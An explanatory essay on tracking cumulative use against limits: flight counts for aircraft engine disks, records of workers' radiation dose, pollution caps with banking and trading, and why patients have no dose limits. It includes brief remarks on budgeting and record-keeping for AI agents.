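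The engine's own count is no substitute, as this invented history shows.

| Event | Engine's count | Disk's count |
|---|---|---|
| New disk goes into engine A | 2,000 | 0 |
| Disk comes out of engine A | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Disk goes into engine B | 11,000 | 6,000 |
| Disk comes out of engine B | 15,500 | 10,500 |

With a limit of 16,000, the disk has 5,500 flights left. A buyer who looked only at engine B's count would think the disk had 500. A buyer who knew only about the disk's flights in engine B would think it had 11,500, and could fly it 6,000 flights past its limit. Under FAA guidance (2025), an engine's count may restart at zero after the manufacturer rebuilds it. A rebuild doesn't remove the fatigue from a used disk, so the disk needs its own count.

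For some engines, the limit also depends on how much thrust the engine produces. Suppose a disk may make 20,000 flights at a lower thrust rating or 15,000 at a higher one. If engineers add up the fractions of life used at each rating, as in Miner's rule, 6,000 flights use up 30% of the disk's life at the lower rating and 40% at the higher. The number of flights alone doesn't show how much life has been used, so operators also record the thrust rating on IATA's standard form.

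### The duty to label a removed part

American operators have long had to keep records for the life-limited parts installed on their aircraft. But before 2002, nobody had to record how much use a part had accumulated if they removed it and did not plan to reuse it, so it could be scrapped with nothing to show its age. The FAA's *Safe Disposition of Life-Limited Aircraft Parts* (2002) reports that the agency had found parts flying beyond their limits during accident investigations and routine checks, and had seen parts sent for scrap reinstalled on aircraft. Congress ordered a new rule, which became section 43.10 of the federal aviation rules.

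eCFR's *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts* requires anyone who removes such a part to control it in a way that deters its use past the limit. They can record its "life status", meaning its accumulated cycles or hours, or put that figure on a tag or on the part itself. They can also store the part separately with a record, or mutilate it so that nobody could make it look airworthy. Anyone who removes a part and later sells it must pass on the tag, mark or record, unless they have mutilated the part. The duty to control a part doesn't apply when a mechanic removes it for maintenance and puts it back on the same aircraft before the next flight.

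Some companies argued that the rule should cover only parts that had reached their limits. The FAA replied that nobody can tell whether a part has reached its limit unless everyone who removed it kept the count up to date. It added that most parts are retired with a few flights left, because reinstalling them isn't worth the labour. The reply is convincing, since a later buyer could mistakenly overuse a nearly exhausted disk that has no label. The rule also applies to people who hold no FAA certificate, such as a firm that dismantles old aircraft.

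### A reliable total or a complete history

A "back-to-birth" record documents every period of a part's use since its manufacture, which is more than the law usually requires. In 2009 a lawyer for Phoenix Heliparts, a helicopter company, complained that a local FAA office was demanding such records. The FAA's *Determining Life Status of Life-Limited Parts* (2009) answered that the rules don't require them. An operator must show the part's current total use with sufficient certainty and be able to explain how it arrived at that figure. It must trace the part to its origin only if the records are too incomplete to establish the total any other way.

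According to IATA, European rules are similar, but they require a record of every earlier installation when the limit depends on the engine.

Buyers and leasing companies commonly demand the complete history anyway. A leasing company expects to sell or lease the engine again, and the price of each part depends on how much remaining life the company can prove. IATA complains that these demands keep growing. Once some buyers insist on an extra document, others become reluctant to accept a part without it, and owners often can't obtain the document years after the event.

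IATA's explanation is plausible, although it has an interest here because its member airlines save money by fitting used parts. A buyer who is satisfied that a disk is safe may still refuse it for fear that the next buyer won't be. One benefit of this pressure is that it gives airlines a financial reason to look after their records even when no inspector is likely to read them.

### When part of the history is missing

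Suppose a disk made 7,000 flights for one airline and 2,000 for its present one. In between, it spent 14 months with an airline that went bankrupt, and the records from those months are missing. The present owner can search the files of repair shops and the files for the engines that contained the disk. If a leasing company has repossessed the aircraft, IATA would accept records from an engineering firm that the leasing company hires, with a letter explaining the situation.

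Reliable evidence of the disk's total use when it left the bankrupt airline may satisfy the FAA, though perhaps not a buyer. If the owner finds no evidence, the disk is probably scrap. European rules require an operator to replace a life-limited part that lacks satisfactory evidence of its used life.

The FAA's 2025 guidance is equally strict about estimates. An owner who has lost the records for a whole aircraft may swear to a best estimate of the airframe's flying time, but for life-limited parts the guidance accepts "only the actual record, since new". The guidance is not binding and mostly doesn't apply to airlines. It seems stricter than the 2009 letter, but the two are compatible if the letter allows an operator to rely on a well-supported running total and the guidance forbids guessing at a missing one.

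The owner could instead assume the worst, that the disk made six flights a day throughout the missing 14 months. That would add about 2,550 flights, for a total of 11,550. This count would be safe if the bankrupt airline could not have flown the disk more often or at a higher thrust, but proving that usually requires the missing records.

### Forged certificates

A complete file is useless if someone has forged it. AOG Technics, a small British company, sold aircraft engine parts with forged papers from January 2019 to July 2023. Most were for the CFM56, the engine used on many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. The parts were mainly items such as seals, bolts, washers and dampers. The forgeries concerned the parts' origin and condition, not a count of flights, but a buyer also relies on strangers' paperwork for flight counts.

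In *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*, the judge, Picken (2026), describes how the company's director falsified authorised release certificates. These are signed statements that a new part matches its approved design, or that an approved workshop has properly repaired a used one. Zamora obtained about 140 apparently genuine certificates from an employee of the Portuguese airline TAP and altered them. Later he made his own with help from a graphic designer. Emails to customers carried the names of managers who seem not to have existed. AOG sold 60,234 parts with false certificates for about £6.9 million.

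The fraud ended almost by chance. In June 2023, while discussing the correct version of a damper with the engine's manufacturer, TAP mentioned that AOG had supplied some. Safran, one of the manufacturer's two parent companies, found that it had never employed the person named on the certificate. Two weeks later TAP had confirmation of the forgery. Airlines then grounded aircraft to remove the parts. American Airlines had never dealt with AOG directly, but found that AOG's parts had affected 28 engines.

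Known losses came to £39.3 million, more than five times what AOG earned from the forgeries. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading. In February 2026 Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison and banned him from running a company for eight years. The Serious Fraud Office's *AOG Technics Ltd* lists legal action over the proceeds of the crime as still open.

Zamora maintained that he had believed the parts were airworthy. Picken answered that nobody could know without genuine documents. Some of the parts may well have been sound, but the airlines still had to remove them.

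Companies that issue these certificates must keep copies, so any customer could have asked the named issuer to confirm one. Fifty customers bought parts with false certificates over four and a half years, which suggests that few of them asked. AOG also used some certificates for several sales. Each customer saw only its own copy, but a shared register of certificate numbers could have flagged the repeats.

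### Workers with many employers

Nuclear plants bring in contractors when they shut down to refuel, and many of these workers then move on to another plant. A contractor who received 1.5 rem at each of four American plants in one year would have a total dose of 6 rem, above the annual limit of 5 rem, but each plant's own records would show only 1.5 rem.

NRC rules require a site to find out what dose a monitored worker has already received that year. The site may accept a signed statement from the worker or the last employer, so the record follows the worker much as a tag stays with a part.

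For each quarter when a worker may have been exposed but has no record, the site must cut that year's allowance by 1.25 rem, a quarter of the 5 rem annual limit. The site also can't use that worker for a planned special exposure, which requires a lifetime history. Unlike the rule for disks, this keeps the person employable, but the deduction can be smaller than the dose they received. A worker who received 4 rem in the missing quarter could still receive another 3.75 rem that year, for a total of 7.75 rem.

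The United States also has a central database, which ORISE, a research institute, manages for the NRC. It processes more than 150,000 records a year. Draft tables for the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026) include one on how "transient individuals" affect the statistics. If the NRC only combined the sites' reports, the contractor in the example would appear as four people with 1.5 rem each. Most of the report's figures come from annual reports. A database that sites update once a year can show that a worker exceeded the limit, but it can't prevent this from happening.

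### Canada's central account

Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations* (2021) require the companies that read dosimeters to send each nuclear worker's doses to the National Dose Registry, as often as their licences specify. The companies identify each worker by Social Insurance Number, current and previous names, gender, and date and place of birth. The previous surname matters because a worker who changes surname after marrying could otherwise be recorded as two people, each with only part of the total dose.

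Health Canada's *The Canadian National Dose Registry and Its Contribution to Occupational Radiation Protection* (2014) reports that the registry recalculates a worker's total for the current period whenever a new dose arrives, then compares it with the limit. If the total is too high, the registry automatically notifies the responsible regulator. It sent fewer than 20 such notices a year while employers were monitoring about 160,000 workers.

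| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that read dosimeters | Nuclear plants and some other licensed sites |
| How often | As each licence specifies | Once a year |
| How records are matched | Social Insurance Number, names and birth details | Social Security number or another official number |
| Automatic alert near the limit | No, only after the worker exceeds it | No |

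The Canadian registry already calculates the total, so it could warn the worker and employer at, for example, 80% of the limit rather than only after the worker exceeds it. Even that warning might arrive late. If workers wear each dosimeter for three months, a dose from January may not reach the registry until April. Sites therefore need their own daily readings to control a job while it is under way.

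Health Canada's *National Dose Registry* says workers can now look up their histories online, and employers should normally get the records from the workers. The registry holds records for about one million people. It offers five-year totals for either the previous five calendar years or the nuclear regulator's fixed five-year blocks, which began in 2001.

Canadian nuclear workers may receive up to 50 mSv in one year and 100 mSv in a fixed five-year block. The count towards the five-year limit restarts with each block, so a worker with no dose from 2021 to 2023 could receive 50 mSv in each of the next four years, two in the block ending in 2025 and two in the block starting in 2026. The worker would receive 200 mSv in four years without breaking either limit. The lifetime record would still include the full dose, but no limit applies to the lifetime total.

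### Correcting an entry

A registry also needs a procedure for correcting false readings, such as one from a dosimeter left in an X-ray room overnight. The Federal Provincial Territorial Radiation Protection Committee's *Guidelines for Making Changes to Dose-Related Information in the National Dose Registry* (2006) set one out for X-ray workers in Canada. The employer must investigate and explain the requested change. The worker must sign a statement accepting it, and the regulator decides whether to approve it. A company that reads dosimeters can correct its own processing errors without approval, but must keep a permanent record of every change.

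Asking for the worker's signature is sensible because an employer may prefer a lower figure, while the worker may need the original figure for a later compensation claim. The signature offers less protection when the worker also wants a low figure.

### Covered dosimeters at Fukushima

In July 2012 the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that an executive of Build-Up, a subcontractor at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant, had told workers to cover their dosimeters with lead. The company later acknowledged that some had done so. The executive had warned them that they would otherwise soon reach the annual limit of 50 mSv and lose their work.

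If a cover blocked 30% of the radiation from reaching a dosimeter, a worker whose record showed 50 mSv would have received about 71 mSv. A national registry would store the false figure as if it were true. Comparing colleagues' readings wouldn't help much if the whole team used covers. An independent measurement of the radiation in the work area would be a better check, because an inspector could use it to calculate an expected dose for the hours each person spent there.

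A dose limit protects a worker's health, but reaching it can end the worker's income and means the subcontractor loses someone it has trained. Both therefore have an incentive to keep recorded doses low, though only the worker bears any later cancer risk. An employer can weaken that incentive by guaranteeing other work at the same pay to anyone who reaches the limit.

False entries also damage research. Registries supply the dose histories for long-term studies of cancer, and *Canadian National Dose Registry of Radiation Workers* (Zieliński, Shilnikova and Krewski, 2008) reviews more than half a century of research based on Canada's registry. If some doses are recorded as too low, the cancers that follow may make each unit of dose look more dangerous than it is. Leaving out low or zero doses would make an occupation's average dose look too high, and in 2014 Health Canada planned to find out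 whether some occupations were under-reporting them.

### Travelling records and central accounts

A record that travels with a part or worker can cross borders and needs no central office, but one careless or dishonest holder can make it unreliable for everyone who uses it later. A central record survives an employer's bankruptcy and can add up doses from unconnected sites. Its weaknesses are delays, the need to protect personal data, and coverage that ends at the national border. IAEA's *Radiation Dose Records Centralized with New Tool* notes that some countries, particularly in Africa and in Asia and the Pacific, still have no central system.

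Records for parts and workers both depend on a unique identity. A 2013 EU directive requires national dose records to include a unique identification number for each worker. Germany derives this identification number from the worker's social insurance number through one-way encryption, so nobody can use it to recover the social insurance number. The identification number stays the same when the worker changes jobs. Some countries also give workers a "radiation passport" for jobs at other sites or abroad.

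Unlike a machine part, an AI agent has no permanent serial number. An operator can copy it or restart it under a new name in seconds, so a record of past use tied to that name would restart as well. It is safer to tie the record to something the agent can't replace, such as the organisation that owns it or the bank account it spends from.

Both also need entries from someone with little reason to falsify them, or entries that are easy to check with their source. For an AI agent's payments, the bank is a better source than the agent's own log.

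Every record of past use needs a rule for missing data that doesn't reward anyone for losing it. Aviation operators generally scrap a part with a gap in its record instead of estimating its past use. They can afford to replace a disk, but it would be cruel to treat a worker the same way. An AI operator could deduct from an agent's budget the most that the agent might have used. If an agent can spend at most $10,000 an hour and the payment record is missing for three hours, the operator would deduct $30,000 until someone recovers the true figure. Without an hourly cap, there would be no maximum to deduct.

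## How is a pollution limit shared out, and can unused allowance be saved or sold?

An airline can't transfer a retired disk's unused flights to another disk, because each disk cracks separately. A river, by contrast, receives the combined waste of every farm and factory that drains into it, so regulators set one total limit and divide it among the sources. A source that doesn't need its whole share may want to save or sell the rest.

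### What the water can absorb

When a river, lake or bay fails a water quality standard, the US Clean Water Act requires the state to set a total maximum daily load (TMDL) for each pollutant responsible. This is the most of that pollutant that can enter the water without breaking the standard. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* divides it into three parts:

TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

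ΣWLA is the sum of the wasteload allocations, which are the shares of point sources such as sewage plants. ΣLA is the sum of the load allocations, which cover natural pollution and diffuse sources such as runoff from fields. MOS is a margin of safety for errors in the science.

Suppose a river can absorb 1,000 pounds of phosphorus a day. The state keeps 100 pounds as a margin, allocates 400 to sewage plants and leaves 500 for farms. If the plants release their full 400 pounds and the farms release 700, the river receives 1,100 pounds, even though every plant has stayed within its share.

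This can easily happen, because the law treats the two groups differently. A sewage plant needs a permit consistent with its allocation. For diffuse sources, governments rely on a mix of regulations, grants and voluntary schemes.

### Dividing the Chesapeake Bay's limit

The largest TMDL covers the Chesapeake Bay, on the US east coast, where nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae that leave the deep water short of oxygen. In December 2010 the EPA limited the Bay to 185.9 million pounds of nitrogen a year, 25% less than in 2009, according to EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL Fact Sheet* (2015). The agency also limited phosphorus and sediment, and divided the totals among six states, the District of Columbia and 92 segments of the Bay.

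A pound of nitrogen does more damage to the Chesapeake Bay from some rivers than from others. EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL* (2014) scores each river basin by how much the Bay's oxygen would improve for each pound removed there. Sewage plants in Maryland's part of the Susquehanna basin score 9.39, while those on Virginia's upper James River score 0.23. The Susquehanna flows straight into the main Bay, but currents tend to carry pollution from the James out to sea.

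The EPA required larger cuts where they would help more. It estimated how much pollution there would be with no controls and with every available control, and treated the difference as controllable. Sewage plants had to remove 90% of their controllable nitrogen in the basins where cuts would help most, and 67% where they would help least. For farms and other sources, the figures were 76% and 56%.

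The EPA relied on cautious assumptions for its margin of safety, such as high river flows that occur about once in ten years, instead of reserving a number of pounds. But it also counted a segment as meeting the standard if the model showed a failure of 1% or less, because it considered such small failures a flaw in the modelling. Outsiders would find it easier to check a margin stated in pounds.

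### Results in 2026

The governments had agreed to put all the necessary measures in place by 2025. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals* gives the modelled results.

| Pollutant | 2009 | 2025 | Goal | Share of the planned cut achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen (million pounds) | 297.1 | 252.7 | 219.5 | 57% |
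| Phosphorus (million pounds) | 16.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 90% |
| Sediment (billion pounds) | 18.8 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 100% |

These figures can't be compared with those from 2010. The original nitrogen limit implies a load of about 248 million pounds in 2009, but the current estimate for that year is 297.1 million. Anyone who compared the 2025 load with the older estimate would wrongly conclude that nitrogen had increased.

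Sewage plants account for 64% of the nitrogen reduction since 2009. They effectively met their 2025 limits ten years early, according to EPA's *Wastewater Pollution Reduction in the Chesapeake Bay Watershed*. In September, EPA (2026) called for more investment to close the remaining gaps, particularly in farming and developed areas. *The nonpoint source challenge*, a 2025 paper on the Bay, also attributes most of the failure to diffuse pollution, and finds that efforts to reduce it have achieved less than governments expected.

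Permits probably explain part of the difference. But a sewage plant is also easier to measure and upgrade than thousands of fields.

SEJ's *Decades Later, Big Gap Persists For Key Chesapeake Bay Pollution Goals* (2026) reports that the governments have missed all three deadlines for meeting the Bay's pollution goals. They will now work towards the existing targets until 2030 and revised ones until 2040. Spiegel's *Chesapeake Bay gets its best grade in 40 years* (2026) reports that the Bay's health has still improved, and that its latest grade, a C+, is the best in 40 years.

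### Can a daily limit cover a whole year?

The Anacostia River in Washington had too little oxygen and was too cloudy. The EPA approved an annual limit for the pollutants that use up oxygen and a seasonal limit for those that cloud the water. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued because the law requires a daily limit. The EPA argued that some pollutants do their damage slowly, so a river can tolerate a large discharge on one day if the total for the season or year stays low.

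The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Friends of the Earth v. EPA* (2006). Judge Tatel wrote, "Daily means daily, nothing else." The court pointed out that the EPA could ask Congress to change the law, or could amend its own 1978 regulation, in which it had declared every pollutant suitable for a daily load. Another appeals court had accepted a similar EPA argument in 2001, finding it absurd to insist on daily limits for every pollutant.

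*Court Ruling Calls for Stronger Daily Pollution Limits into Anacostia River*, by Earthjustice, which represented Friends of the Earth, argues that daily caps reduce peaks that harm fish. This is a good argument for the Anacostia, where heavy storms regularly make the sewers overflow.

It applies less well to the main part of the Chesapeake Bay, which responds to the total over a season or a year and hardly at all to daily changes. After the ruling, the EPA added daily limits for the Bay but derived them from the annual ones. For nitrogen, it divided the annual load by 123.6:

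185.9 million ÷ 123.6 = about 1.5 million pounds a day

The daily figure of 1.5 million pounds is nearly three times the average daily load under the annual limit. If the Bay received that much every day, the total for the year would be about 549 million pounds. The daily figure therefore can't replace the annual limit, and the EPA still recommends annual limits in permits for nitrogen and phosphorus, with limits over shorter periods where local waters need them.

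### How cap-and-trade works

A TMDL requires officials to decide how much each group of sources must cut, while under cap-and-trade they set the total and let the sources decide among themselves who will make the cuts.

The regulator issues allowances equal to the cap, either free or by auction. Each allowance permits one ton or tonne of emissions. Companies measure their emissions during the year, then must surrender enough allowances to cover them, which the regulator cancels. American power plants measure sulphur dioxide with monitors in their chimneys, while most companies in the EU system calculate their carbon dioxide from the fuel they burn and have an independent verifier check the result.

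A company with spare allowances can sell them, which is called trading, or save them for a later year if the rules allow it, which is called banking. Using a later year's allowances early is called borrowing.

### Two firms over two years

Suppose firms A and B would each emit 100 tonnes a year without controls. The cap is 160 tonnes in the first year and 120 in the second, and each firm receives half the allowances. Firm A can cut up to 60 tonnes a year at €10 a tonne, while Firm B's cuts cost €40 a tonne.

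| What the rules permit | Emissions in year 1 | Emissions in year 2 | Total | Cost of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 160 | 120 | 280 | €3,000 |
| Trading | 160 | 120 | 280 | €1,800 |
| Trading, with 20 tonnes banked | 140 | 140 | 280 | €1,200 |
| Trading, with 20 tonnes borrowed | 180 | 100 | 280 | €2,400 |

Without trading, each firm must cut 20 tonnes in the first year and 40 in the second. With trading, firm A makes all 40 tonnes of cuts in the first year and sells 20 allowances to firm B. At a price of €25 each, firm B pays €500 instead of spending €800 on its own cuts, and firm A receives €500 for extra cuts that cost it €200.

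With banking, firm A cuts the full 60 tonnes in the first year and saves 20 allowances. The firms use these in the second year, so firm B never has to make its expensive cuts.

Borrowing costs more than trading alone in this example because it moves cuts into a year when firm A has no cheap ones left. The firms would borrow only if they expected cuts to become cheaper or needed time to install equipment. If firm B borrowed 20 tonnes and never repaid them, total emissions would be 300 tonnes instead of 280.

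### Early cuts under the Acid Rain Program

The US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, shows how strongly banking can encourage early cuts. It limited sulphur dioxide from power plants, starting with the dirtiest in 1995. In 2000 it added most of the rest and tightened the cap. Companies could bank unused allowances without limit but could not borrow from future years.

In 1995 the plants emitted about 5.3 million tons, although they had allowances for about 8.7 million. By the end of 1999, companies had saved more than 11 million allowances. They began to use these in 2000, when emissions were about 11.2 million tons, more than a million tons above what that year's new allowances covered.

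Banking was only part of the reason for the early cuts, since cheaper rail transport had already made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming attractive to many plants. But without banking, a plant that could easily cut more than required would have had little reason to do so before 2000.

Anyone who saved allowances also risked the government changing the rules. The EPA later set stricter limits for eastern power plants, and companies could not use their old allowances to meet them. The price of an allowance fell from more than $1,000 in 2005 to less than $1 by 2012.

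### Europe's surplus

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 with a three-year trial phase. Governments had little reliable data on companies' emissions and issued too many allowances. When the first verified emissions figures came out in the spring of 2006, the allowance price fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks.

Companies could not carry trial allowances into the next phase, which began in 2008. Spare allowances would be worthless after the final surrender, and by the end of 2007 the price was only a few cents. This rule removed any reason to make extra cuts near the end of the trial, but it also kept the trial's surplus from permitting more emissions in later years.

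From 2008 companies could carry unused allowances forward. The financial crisis then reduced industrial output and emissions, but governments kept issuing allowances under a cap set before it. By 2013 companies held about 2 billion spare allowances, roughly a year's emissions, and the price had fallen below €5. Letting companies carry allowances forward kept the price from falling to zero, but it also preserved the surplus.

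Since 2019 the EU has used a "market stability reserve" to absorb the surplus. If more than 1,096 million unused allowances are in circulation, the EU withholds allowances equal to 24% of the total in circulation from future auctions and puts them in the reserve. With 1,200 million in circulation, for example, it would withhold 288 million. If the total falls below 400 million, the EU releases 100 million from the reserve.

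The EU also cancels allowances when the reserve becomes too large. By the end of 2024 it had cancelled 3.2 billion, according to Emirates7. This tightened the existing cap in response to evidence that it had been too loose.

### The EU rules in 2026

The EU's cap currently falls by 4.3% a year, and the rate will rise to 4.4% in 2028, according to ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets. The percentage applies to a fixed starting amount, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year until the rate changes. If the 4.4% rate continued, the EU would stop issuing new allowances around 2039.

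Under the present rules, the EU cancels any allowances in the reserve above 400 million. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed ending these cancellations and keeping the allowances as a buffer (*EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market*). Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* reports that in November the European Parliament backed a compromise with the Council, which represents national governments, to raise the threshold to 700 million.

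A larger reserve would help the EU respond to a shortage, but each allowance kept there instead of being cancelled could still permit a tonne of emissions. The higher threshold could eventually permit up to 300 million tonnes more than the old one.

On 17 July 2026 the Commission also proposed slowing the fall in the cap to 3.7% a year from 2031 to 2035 and 1.7% after that, so the EU would issue allowances into the 2040s. OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* reports that the share of surplus allowances withheld each year would fall from 24% to 12% in 2028. These changes are not yet law.

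ICAP considers the cap's slower fall consistent with the EU's target of cutting net emissions by 90% by 2040. *Out of balance*, from the German research institute Öko-Institut, warns that a higher cap could weaken the price signal and lead companies to keep polluting equipment for longer. This risk is serious because companies that expect more allowances in the 2040s have less reason to replace a furnace in the 2030s.

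### Banking can create later peaks

A company that has saved allowances for years can use many of them at once. For carbon dioxide the timing matters little, because the gas stays in the air for centuries and the warming it causes depends mainly on the total emitted. Early cuts help slightly, because they delay some of the warming.

If pollution does its damage within a season, a peak can be harmful even if earlier years were clean. Regulators in the north-eastern United States faced this problem with nitrogen oxides, which form smog in summer. They let companies save unused allowances for later years but discounted some of the saved allowances when the total saved grew large.

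The discount applied when companies' banked allowances exceeded 10% of the season's cap. For example, if the cap was 500,000 tons and companies had banked 100,000 allowances, a tenth of the cap was 50,000, or half the banked total. Companies could then use half of their banked allowances at full value, but needed two allowances from the other half to cover each ton. A plant with 1,000 banked allowances could emit an extra 750 tons instead of 1,000.

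An AI operator who allows banking needs a similar safeguard. If an agent with a loss budget of $1,000 a day could save all of it for 90 days, it could lose $90,000 in one day. A cap on how much the agent may save would prevent this but leave it with somewhat less flexibility.

### Trading can move pollution to a worse place

In the example of the two firms, trading left the total unchanged but moved 20 tonnes of emissions from firm A to firm B. If firm B is next to a city, more people will breathe those emissions.

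In 2018 Ron Chan and colleagues compared actual emissions under the Acid Rain Program in 2002 with an estimate of what they would have been without trading. They found that trading saved about $200 million a year but added about $2 billion in damage to health, because it moved emissions towards the more populated east. Defenders of the program correctly point out that some of the largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants in the Midwest, and that every plant still had to obey local air quality rules, but this doesn't rule out harm from trading.

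The estimate depends on how the researchers valued deaths and on what they assumed each plant would have emitted otherwise. But the damage is about ten times the savings, so the conclusion would hold even if either figure had a large error.

Exchange ratios can correct for location. The EPA let each government around the Chesapeake Bay move pollution between its own river basins at specified ratios, as long as the water still met every standard. By the EPA's scores, a pound from a sewage plant on Virginia's lower Potomac affects the Bay as much as 24 pounds from one on the upper James (5.54 ÷ 0.23), so Virginia would need to cut 24 pounds on the upper James to offset one extra pound on the lower Potomac.

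These ratios protect oxygen in the main Bay but not the stretch of river that receives the extra pollution. That stretch still needs local limits.

### Borrowing relies on a promise

A company that banks unused allowances has already cut its pollution. If it borrows from future allowances instead, it only promises to make cuts later, and it may go bankrupt first or persuade the government to forgive the debt.

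The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had a rule of this kind for countries. A country that exceeded its target for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the excess plus another 30% in the next period. Canada was far above its target and withdrew from the treaty before it had to make up the excess.

Supporters of borrowing reply that it can prevent a price spike when a cold winter or a broken reactor raises emissions for a year. In practice, the EU system has allowed a little borrowing. Companies have received each year's free allowances before the deadline for surrendering the previous year's, so they could use the new ones to cover a shortfall. This is a sensible compromise because the debt is small and comes due within a year, but it works only while a company expects more free allowances.

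### Fines with repayment

If the only penalty for exceeding a pollution cap is a fine, companies can pay to exceed it. Suppose a company is 1,000 tonnes short of allowances, which cost €70 a tonne, and the fine is €40 a tonne. The company saves €30,000 by paying the fine, and the extra 1,000 tonnes stay in the air.

For this reason, the American and European systems also require companies to make up missing allowances. In the Acid Rain Program, a company without enough allowances paid $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation since 1990, and lost the same number of allowances from the following year. The EU fine is €100 a tonne, also adjusted for inflation, and the company must still surrender the missing allowances the next year. At an allowance price of €70, a shortfall would cost at least €170 a tonne, so complying on time would be cheaper.

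A company that borrows from its future allowance can restore the total by polluting less later, but this can't undo damage the earlier pollution caused. If a sewage plant's excess nitrogen kills fish this summer, a smaller discharge next summer won't bring them back. The company might also go out of business before it makes up the difference. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring a deposit from companies in financial trouble.

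### When is a transfer harmless?

A transfer leaves the total harm unchanged only if a unit of pollution does the same damage wherever and whenever it is emitted. Carbon dioxide comes closest, because it spreads through the whole atmosphere and stays there. For other greenhouse gases, whether the harm stays the same also depends on the agreed conversion to CO2-equivalent. Sulphur dioxide does very different damage in different places, and the damage nitrogen does in a bay depends on which river carries it there and on the season.

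A transfer may be unfair even if it leaves total harm unchanged. Under the linear model, a radiation worker who sold unused dose to a colleague would leave the expected number of cancers unchanged, but the colleague would bear the added risk. The NRC's proposed dose extensions avoid this problem because they let workers reuse only their own unused dose.

Two AI agents that spend from one company's account could reasonably share a budget for financial losses, since a dollar lost by either agent costs the company the same. This reasoning doesn't extend to leaked medical records, because if one clinic's agent leaks nothing and a second clinic's agent uses the spare allowance to leak twice as much, the second clinic's patients don't benefit from the first clinic's lack of leaks.

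## Why are patients exempt from dose limits?

International radiation protection standards set dose limits for workers and the public but not for patients, mainly because a patient who has a scan gets the benefit as well as the risk, unlike a radiation worker who takes on a colleague's dose.

The ICRP also requires justification, which means that an exposure must do more good than harm, and optimisation, which means keeping the exposure as low as reasonably achievable. Doctors must meet both requirements when they expose a patient, but no dose limit applies.

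Optimisation also works differently for patients. Under the EU directive reproduced in *System of Radiation Protection*, protecting workers and the public includes reducing the number of people exposed. For patients, the aim is a dose that suits the medical purpose. A dose too low to produce a clear image exposes the patient without benefit. In radiotherapy, doctors may give a tumour 60 gray to kill its cells.

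### Justifying each exposure

ICRPaedia's *Information for healthcare providers* describes three levels of justification. At the most general level, society accepts that the proper use of radiation in medicine does more good than harm. Medical bodies then decide which procedures suit which patients, such as chest X-rays for people with certain symptoms. Finally, a doctor decides whether the procedure will do an individual patient more good than harm.

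A simple X-ray for a patient with the usual symptoms normally needs no further justification. A high-dose procedure needs to be justified for the individual patient, taking into account the expected dose, the alternatives and any information about earlier examinations.

ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) warns that dose limits for patients "would often do more harm than good", because many patients' illnesses threaten them more than the radiation does. Suppose a cancer patient has had five scans of 10 mSv this year, and a sixth would show whether the treatment is working. An annual cap of 50 mSv would prevent the sixth scan, and the patient might continue with a drug that does nothing.

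### Why past dose doesn't change the risk of the next scan

Computed tomography (CT) combines many X-ray measurements into a detailed image of the body. A scan of 10 mSv, or 1 rem, adds about a 0.05% risk of fatal cancer by the NRC's risk figure. If a is the risk per unit of dose, D is the dose a patient has already received and d is the dose from the next scan, the next scan adds:

a × (D + d) − a × D = a × d

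The past dose, D, cancels out. The table compares two patients who need the same scan.

| | Patient having a first scan | Patient having a 50th scan |
|---|---|---|
| Dose already received | 0 mSv | 490 mSv |
| Risk from earlier scans | 0% | 2.45% |
| Risk added by this scan | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Total risk afterwards | 0.05% | 2.5% |

If the scan has a 1% chance of saving either patient's life, that benefit is 20 times the added risk for both. Refusing the 50th scan would leave the second patient with the 2.45% risk and take away the benefit. *Proper Use of Radiation Dose Metric Tracking for Patients Undergoing Medical Imaging* (American Association of Physicists in Medicine, 2024) uses the same reasoning to reject a lifetime limit for patients.

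The same equation applies to a nuclear worker, whose fifth rem adds no more risk than the first. The linear model alone therefore can't explain why workers have limits and patients don't. AAPM attributes the difference to the fact that workers get no medical benefit from their exposure.

A worker's dose limit restricts how much risk an employer may impose on one person over many jobs. The regulator needs the worker's total dose to enforce it, even though that total doesn't show how dangerous the next job is. A doctor deciding whether to order a scan can't change the patient's earlier doses, so the decision should depend only on the benefit and risk of that scan, not on the patient's lifetime total.

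### When a patient's history does matter

Earlier images can change the benefit of a new scan. If a patient had a good head scan at one hospital this morning, a second hospital may learn nothing by repeating it. The doctor needs to see the earlier image but does not need a running total of dose.

Past dose matters directly when radiation can damage tissue. Some heart procedures, for example, use live X-ray images to guide instruments, and the radiation from a long procedure can injure the skin. If the skin hasn't healed before the next exposure, the damage can go deeper. AAPM considers it reasonable to check a patient's dose from the last two or three months before such procedures.

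The argument about cancer also depends on a straight-line relationship between dose and risk. ICRPaedia notes that at higher doses and dose rates, risk often rises more steeply than in simple proportion. If the risk were aD + bD², the next scan would add:

a × d + b × (2Dd + d²)

This includes D, so a higher past dose would make the next scan more dangerous. AAPM replies that it knows of no biological mechanism by which earlier exposure increases the cancer risk from later scans. That is reassuring for scans months apart, because cells have time to repair damage between them. AAPM's position is less certain for a patient who has several high-dose scans within a few days.

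### How many patients receive high doses?

*Cumulative effective dose from recurrent CT examinations in Europe* describes a study by Rehani and colleagues of about 2.5 million patients at 324 hospitals. The study found that 1.33% of the patients, or roughly 33,000 people, had received at least 100 mSv from CT. By the NRC's risk figure, 100 mSv adds about a 1 in 200 risk of dying from cancer.

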